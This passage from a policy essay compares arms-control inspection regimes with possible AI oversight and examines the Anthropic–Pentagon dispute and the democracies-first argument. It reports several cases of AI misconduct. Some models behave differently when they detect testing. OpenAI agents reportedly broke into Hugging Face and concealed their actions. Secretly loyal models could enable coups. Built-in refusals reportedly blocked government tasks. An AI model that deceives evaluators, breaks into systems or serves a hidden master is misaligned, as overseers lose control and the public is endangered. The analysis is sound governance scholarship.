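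Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could count only what governments declared. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock of chemical weapons. Less than six months later, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a Soviet-designed nerve agent, and Britain blamed Russia. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse, but no country used this power in the treaty's first 25 years.

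Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after the United States threatened to bomb it for killing civilians with sarin. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals within a year, in the middle of a civil war, but it kept some back and used sarin again in 2017. Russia then vetoed an extension for the UN investigators who had blamed Syria's government. Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, got around the veto in 2018 by voting to let the OPCW's own staff name those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These measures had little effect on Syria's behaviour, but they did produce an official finding that its government was responsible for chemical attacks.

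The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would not catch cheats and might expose companies' secrets. The first objection has some merit, because a laboratory can destroy its cultures before a visit and regrow them from a vial afterwards. But even imperfect inspections might have exposed a programme as large as the Soviet Union's.

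The control of smallpox samples is a closer parallel to two rival powers holding dangerous AI. After a WHO campaign with American and Soviet support eradicated the disease, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or gave them up. Since the 1980s, one American and one Russian laboratory have officially held all remaining samples, and the WHO inspects both every two years. No escape is known under this arrangement, but it also depends on honest declarations. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington, and the Russian laboratory once belonged to Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

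### CERN as a joint operator

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shows that countries can run a very complex project together. Twelve states founded it in 1954, and it now has about twice as many members. Each has one vote on the governing council and pays roughly according to its national income. This arrangement has made CERN's funding steadier than a national project's. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a larger American collider after spending about $2 billion on it. CERN approved its Large Hadron Collider the next year, repaired it after a serious fault in 2008, and used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

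However, CERN has few secrets, as Bostrom points out, because its founding treaty bars military work and requires it to publish its results. A member could therefore gain little by seizing the laboratory, but it could gain a great deal by seizing an AGI project.

CERN also had to judge a remote risk of catastrophe when critics feared that its collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A group made up mostly of CERN's own physicists reviewed the danger in 2008 and pointed out that cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm. The argument was sound, but CERN was assessing its own project, and lawsuits in several countries failed to stop the experiment. AGI has no comparable natural record, so a joint AI project would need reviewers from outside it.

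### What separated success from failure

| Body | Where it may look | Information from outside the country | Who can block a response | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Declared sites, and more under the Additional Protocol | Satellite images, other governments' intelligence | Any permanent member of the Security Council | Uranium and plutonium, by weight |
| WHO | Wherever the host government allows | News, charities and other unofficial reports | The host government | Outbreaks, once people fall ill |
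| OPCW | Declared sites, and others after a challenge | Victims' samples, other governments' intelligence | Permanent members can block UN sanctions, but not a vote of OPCW members | Chemical stocks, by weight |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nowhere | None of its own | Any permanent member of the Security Council | Nothing |

Funding has mattered less than these other conditions. A better-funded IAEA would still have no access to Isfahan. But an underfunded body depends on its largest donors, and an AI inspectorate would compete for staff with companies that pay some researchers millions of dollars a year.

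Agreement among the great powers has mattered most, because the other conditions usually follow from it. The Security Council let inspectors go anywhere in Iraq in 1991, as the Cold War was ending. Russia and China helped to sanction Iran in 2006 but opposed even reporting it in 2026. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. On this view, the United States and China will not accept a similar AI treaty until they agree on what a stable balance would look like.

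The nuclear treaty is also an easier case than AI would be. It let five countries keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects the countries that agreed to forgo them. The agency has never had to search for a weapons programme in a country with a UN Security Council veto. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the United States and China, so the OPCW, whose inspectors spent years inside American and Russian chemical weapons plants, is a more useful precedent. But those inspectors were watching both countries destroy weapons they no longer wanted, and neither the United States nor China wants to give up frontier AI.

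### What an AI inspector could count

Inspectors could keep accounts of computing as the IAEA does of plutonium. In 2024 Belfield described 10^26 calculations as the usual threshold at which governments wanted to examine a training run. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, a data centre with 100,000 of them could complete such a run in about a month and do about 1.3 × 10^27 calculations in a year. If inspectors could account for 99% of the year's work, the missing 1% would be about an eighth of a threshold run, too little for a secret run. With a million chips, the missing 1% would be enough for a whole run, so accounting alone fails at the largest sites, as it does with plutonium.

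Inspectors would therefore need something like seals and cameras. Belfield suggests usage reports that omit details of customers' work, visits to confirm that nobody has tampered with the chips, and checks that the reports match what the visits find. He also suggests that companies file a risk assessment before each large run, which would give inspectors a declaration to test.

Undeclared sites would be the harder problem, as they were in Iraq. An oversized power supply, like the one that looked wrong at the supposed transformer factory, would also give away a large data centre, and satellites can see cooling equipment. But computing leaves no waste to sample. Samples from North Korea kept a chemical record of what had happened years earlier, whereas a chip keeps no record of past work unless its makers build one in. AI models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave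 differently, a problem inspectors don't face with uranium.

Governments might fear what inspectors would learn, because a complete list of a country's data centres, with their power lines and defences, would be very useful to anyone planning to attack them. Iran's accusations against the IAEA, whether fair or not, will make that fear harder to ease. Remote checks that reveal only whether a chip is doing declared work would help, but both sides would have to trust the hardware.

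### The UN's scientific panel on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is much weaker than an inspectorate. Its 40 experts, who first met in March 2026, review evidence for governments on non-military AI only. They cannot enter a laboratory, demand a company's records or order anyone to stop work. The panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports have given governments an agreed account of the science since 1990, while global emissions have kept rising.

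The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has at least been quick. Its preliminary report came out on July 1, 2026, and covered seven subjects, from the science of AI to its effects on democracy, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September the panel published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It concluded that companies had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. This is useful to the many governments that have no AI experts to examine the incident. But the panel cannot demand OpenAI's logs, so it depends on what the company and outside evaluators choose to disclose.

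The authority of the UN's AI panel will depend on both governments and scientists accepting it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies decline if they lose either scientific credibility or political legitimacy. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, thinks the panel has already given up too much to reach consensus. He objects that its definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, which could make it harder for governments to hold those people responsible. The September brief partly addresses this objection by criticising the way companies train agents.

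Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, points out that the aviation industry learned to manage danger through incident reports and independent scrutiny. Those reports go to national regulators that can ground an aircraft. Governments could similarly require AI companies to report serious incidents to the panel, but another body would still need the power to act on its findings.

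## Can companies restrain governments?

No inspection body can yet stop a powerful government from misusing AI, and the US government has rejected the idea of creating one. Defenders of private control think companies can provide some restraint, as Bostrom's "dual veto" assumes. Governments have previously demanded companies' help with telephone calls, emails and drone footage, and companies have given in at least as often as they have resisted.

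### Surveillance intermediaries

In *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein studied how companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook resist government surveillance. His term refers to companies that hold so much of people's communication that the state depends on their cooperation for surveillance. These companies can fight court orders they think go too far, disclose what the government asks for, and lobby to change the law. They can also redesign their products, for instance by encrypting messages so that even the company cannot read them.

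These methods differ in who decides. A company that sues leaves the decision to a judge, and one that discloses leaves it to voters and legislators. A company that redesigns its product decides alone, and may block a search that a judge has approved.

Companies do not resist most government requests for data. The Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* (2018) reported that Google received 16,823 requests from American authorities in six months, and that the large technology companies each handed over at least some data in about 80% of cases. Obeying a valid warrant is not a failure, so the harder test of whether companies can restrain governments is how they respond to demands that are unprecedented or possibly illegal.

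In 2016 the FBI had an iPhone belonging to one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, but not its passcode. A magistrate took the unprecedented step of ordering Apple to write software that would disable the phone's protections against passcode guessing. Apple refused, arguing that the government could then demand the same for any phone and that Congress should settle the matter. In March the FBI paid an outside firm to break into the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the order and Apple avoided setting a precedent.

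Google's withdrawal from Project Maven had a similar result. Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against it, and some resigned. In June 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued with other suppliers, including the data company Palantir, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

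### The companies that went along

Telephone companies did much less to protect their customers. After the September 11 attacks, President Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect communications without the warrants that a 1978 law appeared to require. AT&T and other companies helped the agency do this. In 2006 a retired AT&T technician, Mark Klein, described a room in San Francisco where the company copied internet traffic for the NSA. Customers sued, but Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity in 2008, and a judge dismissed the cases the next year.

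The NSA's PRISM programme, which began in 2007, had a firmer legal basis. The agency obtained foreigners' emails and other data from Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Apple and others under rules that a secret court approved, without a separate warrant for each target. Yahoo challenged an order in that court and lost in 2008, after the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day. Yahoo could not tell its customers about the case until 2014. Resistance became much more common after Edward Snowden exposed PRISM in 2013, when the companies had foreign customers to reassure. They went to court for permission to publish figures on secret requests, and Google encrypted the traffic between its data centres.

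Qwest, a telephone company serving the western United States, is the usual example of a firm that refused a government request and suffered for it. Its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, refused to give the NSA customers' call records after September 11 because he thought the request was illegal, according to his lawyer. In 2007 a jury convicted Nacchio of insider trading for selling $52 million of Qwest shares in 2001, when he knew the company was likely to miss its revenue targets. He argued that he had expected secret government contracts to make up the shortfall, and that the NSA withheld one after he turned down an earlier request in February 2001.

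The judge excluded most of the classified evidence, so the public has never seen Nacchio's claim properly tested. The fraud was not a pretext, though, because Qwest had paid $250 million in 2004 to settle accounting charges. But another executive considering a refusal could not rule out that the government had retaliated, and that doubt alone might encourage cooperation.

### Anthropic's two exclusions

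Unlike a telephone company, an AI company supplies the tool that analyses the data, and usually cannot see how the government uses it. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, is the fullest test so far of whether such a company can set limits on government use. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the events, most of them undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

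American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the defence department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not account for how much AI could do with information about Americans.

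On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label designed for suppliers through which an enemy might commit sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Lin noted that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

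Amodei refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the official who had written the case for it emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

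### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth acted under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his actions in different courts. On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Question | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
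| Which law? | A 2010 law on military purchasing | A 2018 law on the security of government supply chains |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential |
| Could Anthropic sabotage Claude? | It cannot reach models already in use, and the department tests new ones | It might change the design of a model |
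| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |

Lin relied partly on the memo in which the government justified the designation and complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also struck down the government-wide ban on Anthropic and the order to contractors. But she left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, pointed out.

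Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the appeals court's opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Its central claim is that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Katsas also warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

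Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas had responded to the argument about Claude's current version by saying the department would soon need a new one, which might behave very differently.

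Katsas has a point about new models. Testing might miss a subtle change, and Anthropic decides how to train each one. But every AI company could alter its next model, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Anthropic stood out because it had openly said what it would not do. If such openness counts as evidence of danger, companies have a reason to keep their objections quiet, which would make them harder for the military to trust.

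Both courts' findings weaken the idea that an AI company can police a government. Lin found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, detect a breach of its terms or switch Claude off, so it had nothing to disclose and no way to intervene. It could still refuse a contract or train the next model differently. Refusing lost it the government's business, and the appeals court accepted its ability to change the next model as a security risk.

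On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected a rehearing because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.

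### What the rivals accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns and would never have a veto over the department. OpenAI announced its own agreement the day Trump cut Anthropic off. OpenAI says the contract allows its models to be used for any lawful purpose but bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the department's standard for classified work. Google reportedly accepted it in April, with wording against the same two uses but no right to block the government's decisions.

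OpenAI's restriction on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because it depends on rules that the Pentagon can partly rewrite. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and a defence secretary can change that policy. Similarly, a promise to obey surveillance law offers little protection where the law has gaps. AEI, a Washington think tank, describes how the Department of Homeland Security obtained people's location data from commercial brokers. The contracts for one product, Locate X, barred any mention of its data in court records. The brokers also stood between the state and its targets, but they helped the state avoid scrutiny.

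### Who elected the company?

Hegseth's strongest argument was that "unelected tech executives" should not decide how the armed forces operate. The appeals court's majority likewise said the president and the secretary should be the ones to balance the competing risks. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but not Amodei. A company that can refuse to help a government with illegal spying can also refuse to help it with something lawful and necessary.

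A company has restrained a government during a war. In 2022 Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request to extend his company's Starlink satellite service to the Crimean port of Sevastopol for an attack on the Russian fleet. He said he did not want his company to be complicit in a major act of war. Even someone who thinks the decision was wise can object that a businessman made it for a country fighting an invasion.

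Anthropic answers that it was only declining to sell something, as any supplier may. This is convincing while the government can buy elsewhere, as it did within hours. It would be much less convincing if one company had a model far ahead of all the others, since its refusal would then limit what the state could do. Anthropic's refusal also applied to the military's use of a product it already had. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the memo, said that Anthropic had suggested the department call it in real time for exceptions to its two limits. Such a call during an operation would be close to the veto Hegseth objected to, though Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

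Congress could remove much of this difficulty by writing the two limits into law. A company that refused would then be enforcing a democratic decision, and the rule would also apply to OpenAI, Google and xAI. Until then, a public refusal at least shows legislators that the law has a gap. Amodei's public refusal did this better than quietly changing Claude's training would have.

### When companies resist

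Companies resist governments mostly when the public is watching. Telephone companies cooperated with the government in secret, and internet companies became much more combative after Snowden's disclosures. Foreign customers add pressure because they can buy from someone else, even though they can't vote in the United States. An AI company that sold mainly to the Pentagon would have neither of these reasons to refuse the government's demands.

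Employees can also be a source of restraint, especially when they are hard to replace. They ended Google's part in Maven, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in 2026. But this restraint may be weakening, since Google signed its 2026 agreement despite objections from hundreds of its staff. If AI does more of the engineering, companies will have less reason to fear resignations.

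A company that refuses a government demand can turn to the courts, but they can be slow or deferential. Judge Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic four weeks after they began. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the second designation, weighing harm to one company against interference with the military during a war.

Dependence on government contracts weakens all these conditions, and the contract revenue may be the smallest part of that dependence. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year, less than 1% of the roughly $14 billion in annual revenue the company was reporting in February 2026. But Anthropic told the court it might lose several billion dollars that year, because Hegseth's order also threatened its business with every company that worked for the military. More than a hundred corporate customers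 told Anthropic they were worried.

Government lawyers later defended a much narrower ban. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for other work. By then some contractors had begun looking for replacements. A government can therefore pressure a company that sells it almost nothing, if enough of the company's customers are government suppliers.

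A company that earns much of its income from the state is even less able to refuse its demands. Palantir, for example, received about two-fifths of its 2025 revenue from the US government. In Tech Policy Press' *Why Palantir's ImmigrationOS Endangers Democracy and the Rule of Law*, Chinmayi Sharma and Sam Adler discuss their draft paper on "immigration enforcement intermediaries", which adapts Rozenshtein's idea to companies that help the state enforce immigration law. Rozenshtein's intermediaries could resist because they earned their money from the people under surveillance, or from advertisers trying to reach them. Government shareholdings in AI companies would move the leading laboratories closer to Palantir's position.

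Governments can also depend on companies. In April 2026, while the government was still defending the designations in court, it discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws, and the NSA reportedly began using it. Anthropic kept some bargaining power because it had something the government could not easily buy elsewhere. That advantage would also make a company's veto harder to justify, because a government that could not replace the supplier would have to accept its terms.

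## Does it matter whether the government is democratic?

Companies can restrain a government only some of the time, so a lot depends on the government's internal restraints. Several prominent people in the AI industry conclude that democracies should have the most powerful systems first.

### The case for putting democracies first

Dario Amodei made this case in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He proposed an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and deny adversaries the equipment they needed. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He hoped that even the worst adversaries would eventually rather accept the same bargain than keep competing.

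Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was blunter in *Situational Awareness*, which he published that June with a chapter titled "The Free World Must Prevail". He expected the US government to be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a dictator with superintelligence might never fall, because machines could watch every citizen and would not rebel. He also thought a comfortable American lead would leave time to make AI safe.

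By January 2026 Amodei was writing more about what democracies might do with AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which says democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He named four tools of oppression: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI that gives strategic advice. He ruled out using surveillance and propaganda against a democracy's own citizens. He found weapons and strategic advice harder to judge, because democracies might need them against autocracies, but he worried that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

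The argument assumes that democracies use power with more restraint than autocracies, disclose more about what they do, and can correct their mistakes.

### Restraint abroad and at home

Democracies very rarely fight each other, as Michael Doyle pointed out in 1983, and most political scientists accept this. But democracies fight other kinds of government fairly often. Alexander Downes found in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006) that in long wars of attrition they were at least as likely as other states to kill enemy civilians deliberately. The only country that has used nuclear weapons in war, the United States, was a democracy. This record should reassure other democracies, such as Canada, more than non-democracies, such as China.

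Whether a government is democratic matters more for how it treats its own people. The best evidence about AI comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of world news, with 28,023 facial-recognition contracts from police and other security agencies. When unrest in a prefecture (a large administrative district) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

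It was harder to find out whether the technology worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people take to the streets but not how much AI the police already own. In weather that usually brings unrest, prefectures with more facial recognition had less unrest than others. An extra standard deviation of AI cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, though the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The cut was more than half when police had also bought cameras. AI that schools, banks and hospitals had bought made no clear difference.

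Repression also helped the companies. Within two years of winning a first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm produced about 49% more software, including commercial products, and became three times as likely to export. This weakens the argument that autocracies stifle the innovation they would need to catch up.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. They studied only one autocracy, so their results can't show that a democracy would behave better. Police in democracies also buy facial recognition, but opponents in a democracy can get it stopped, as they did in 2019 when San Francisco banned its own agencies from using it.

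### What governments disclose

In *Information, Democracy, and Autocracy*, the political scientists Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland measure governments' openness by treating gaps in their published statistics as evidence of secrecy. The latest version of their index, which Hollyer, Ge and colleagues (2024) describe in *Measuring Transparency, Again*, tracks whether countries report 228 economic and social statistics to the World Bank. A statistical model scores each country, giving more weight to the statistics that best separate open governments from closed ones.

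Democracies score higher, and a 2011 paper by the same three researchers found that this held after allowing for national income. They also found that autocracies that publish more data have more protests and strikes, and that mass unrest is more likely to topple their leaders, which gives autocrats a reason to publish less. Published figures let unhappy citizens see that others have the same grounds for complaint. But autocracies that publish more also have fewer coups, so a ruler who fears generals more than crowds may choose openness.

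This supports the democracies-first argument for ordinary government business, but a secret AI project would be different. Voters can punish a government for hiding the unemployment rate because they know the figure exists, but they can't punish it for hiding a programme they have never heard of. The Soviet government admitted the Kyshtym explosion after 32 years, while Americans didn't see the memo showing how close the Goldsboro bomb had come to going off until 52 years after the accident.

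Much of what outsiders know about dangerous behaviour in frontier models comes from American companies, independent evaluators and journalists. A democratic government that moved work on these models into a classified project would lose some of the openness that made it seem the better steward.

### Who has to obey

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many moved slowly or held back, and a special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. Within about three hours, 190 lawmakers had entered the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lost his office the following April.

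Advanced AI could remove that protection, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups*. Even a dictator today needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. If AI could do these jobs, a ruler would need far fewer people to agree. They identify three ways this could happen:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey them personally, so nobody would be in a position to resist or report an illegal order.
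- Someone in an AI project could secretly train its models to serve them, and those models could then spread through the army and government.
- A few senior people could keep the best systems for weapons, hacking, persuasion and strategy to themselves.

They think the most likely plotters are the heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officers, and that even established democracies are at risk. Davidson adds, in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, that a plot need not look like a coup, because an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances one at a time.

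No one has staged an AI-enabled coup, and the argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant skills. But a mild version of the mechanism already appears in the Chinese data. A year after police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. Officers who read the software's output have fewer chances to deliberately overlook a protester than officers on patrol.

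Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several institutions. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Democracies are better placed to do this because their independent courts and legislatures could demand it. But enforcing rules against misuse includes having models refuse unlawful orders, even from their own government. That safeguard has already run into trouble in the United States, where an appeals court accepted the military's fear that Anthropic might build refusals into Claude.

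### Democracies that stop being democratic

A country that is democratic when it starts an AI project may no longer be democratic when the project succeeds. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, combines the ratings of thousands of country experts into a Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the executive. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that 44 countries are becoming less democratic and that only 7% of the world's people live in liberal democracies.

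The United States' score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and the country lost its rating as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. A decline of this size took Viktor Orbán more than four years in Hungary. The score for Congress's ability to check the president fell most, from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest in over a century, while the score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Nord and colleagues note that President Trump fired the inspectors general, the officials who investigate wrongdoing, at 17 or more agencies, including the departments of Defense and Energy, where a national AI project would probably be based.

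Expert ratings can reflect the experts' mood. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, showed little decline in democracy worldwide. The American scores for elections also held steady, though V-Dem reassesses them only in election years. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, so voters could still correct the government through elections. An opposition-controlled Congress may well raise the score that fell furthest.

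The speed of the American decline still matters for AI because Forethought's proposed coalition of democracies would control AGI for up to five years before agreeing on a permanent arrangement, and the United States lost more than a quarter of its V-Dem score in two years. Britain has also joined V-Dem's list of countries in decline, so the list now includes at least two of the coalition's nine proposed founders, and one of them, the United States, would own 52% of the equity. The other members could resist an American president who ignored the rules only if the treaty's checks worked even when the strongest member wanted to escape them.

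### Before and after decisive power

People who say democracies can be trusted with AI may mean that democratic governments behave better now, while they depend on voters, soldiers and courts, or that they would still behave better once AI had given them decisive power over everyone else. Most of the evidence supports only the first claim.

To illustrate how much this matters, suppose that a government facing real checks would avoid abusing decisive AI 90% of the time, and a government without them 30% of the time. These numbers are invented.

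| | Chance that checks apply | Chance of no abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, if AI leaves its checks intact | 80% | 78% |
| Autocracy, if AI leaves its checks intact | 10% | 36% |
| Democracy, if AI replaces most people who could refuse | 20% | 42% |
| Autocracy, if AI replaces most people who could refuse | 0% | 30% |

The democracy is the better holder in both cases, but its advantage shrinks from 42 percentage points to 12. Someone who accepts the argument about coups should therefore care less about which country develops advanced AI first and more about whether that country's checks on power would survive.

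A defender of the democracies-first view could answer that officials who grew up under the rule of law might keep to it without anyone forcing them, and that some victorious democracies have given power back, as the Western Allies did in West Germany and Japan. But those occupiers still had voters, conscripts and a Soviet rival to think about, and no government has held the kind of power at issue here.

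### What Beijing says

The Chinese government denies that a country's political system should affect its right to develop AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, from October 2023, says that all countries have equal rights to the technology "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress, a description that fits Amodei's entente fairly well. In 2026 China and 28 other countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI*.

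When American company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, China dismissed their warnings as "fearmongering", according to the Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). In the same week Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay listing six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the country's political regime. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, noted that Beijing was warning about AI while refusing to slow its development.

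The official tone on loss of control then became more serious. On November 16, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay did not call for a slowdown, and it may reflect the journal's view rather than a change of policy. In a bolder interview with *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, the AI researcher Zeng Yi said it was better to slow down a little and make safety solid, and called for an effective international body (People's Daily, 2026).

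These texts are good evidence that the party fears losing control of AI, since a party that wants to control everything would fear that. They are not evidence that it would use AI gently. Chen lists threats to the regime among the dangers of AI, and by that standard software that suppresses protest counts as a safety measure. A treaty against loss of control could therefore suit Beijing, but one that protected dissidents would not.

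### Does the framing make the race worse?

Presenting AI as a contest between democracy and autocracy increases what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman called enmity, or how much each side dreads losing. In their model, with two teams and a maximum capability of 1, the chance of disaster rises from a third to a half when enmity rises from 0.75 to 1. Amodei's hope, quoted in The Decoder, of using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside" would sound to Chen like the threat on his list. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) takes Anthropic's warnings seriously but objects to using them as a pretext for escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

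The invented numbers give a rough limit on how much risk of catastrophe would justify racing. Suppose racing raises a democracy's chance of reaching decisive AI first from 50% to 80%. If checks survive, the overall chance of no abuse rises from 57% to about 70%, so racing is justified unless it brings more than an 18% chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing worth governing. If AI wears the checks away, the chance of no abuse rises only from 36% to about 40%, and the limit falls to 9%. In Gan's model, which starts from a pessimistic scenario, the risk from racing is far above either limit.

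Supporters of the entente can reply that the enmity is based on facts. If the Chinese Communist Party would use superintelligence to rule forever, Americans are right to fear losing, however politely the rivalry is described. Unilateral restraint might also give China the lead without making anything safer. That is a good argument for keeping advanced chips out of China and a weaker one for building AI faster, because chip controls slow China without speeding up the United States. However, Beijing treats such controls as hostile too.

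In June, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. On November 20, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's short published record of the meeting gives few details. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, without either having to accept the other's form of government.

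## How people outside the controlling country see it

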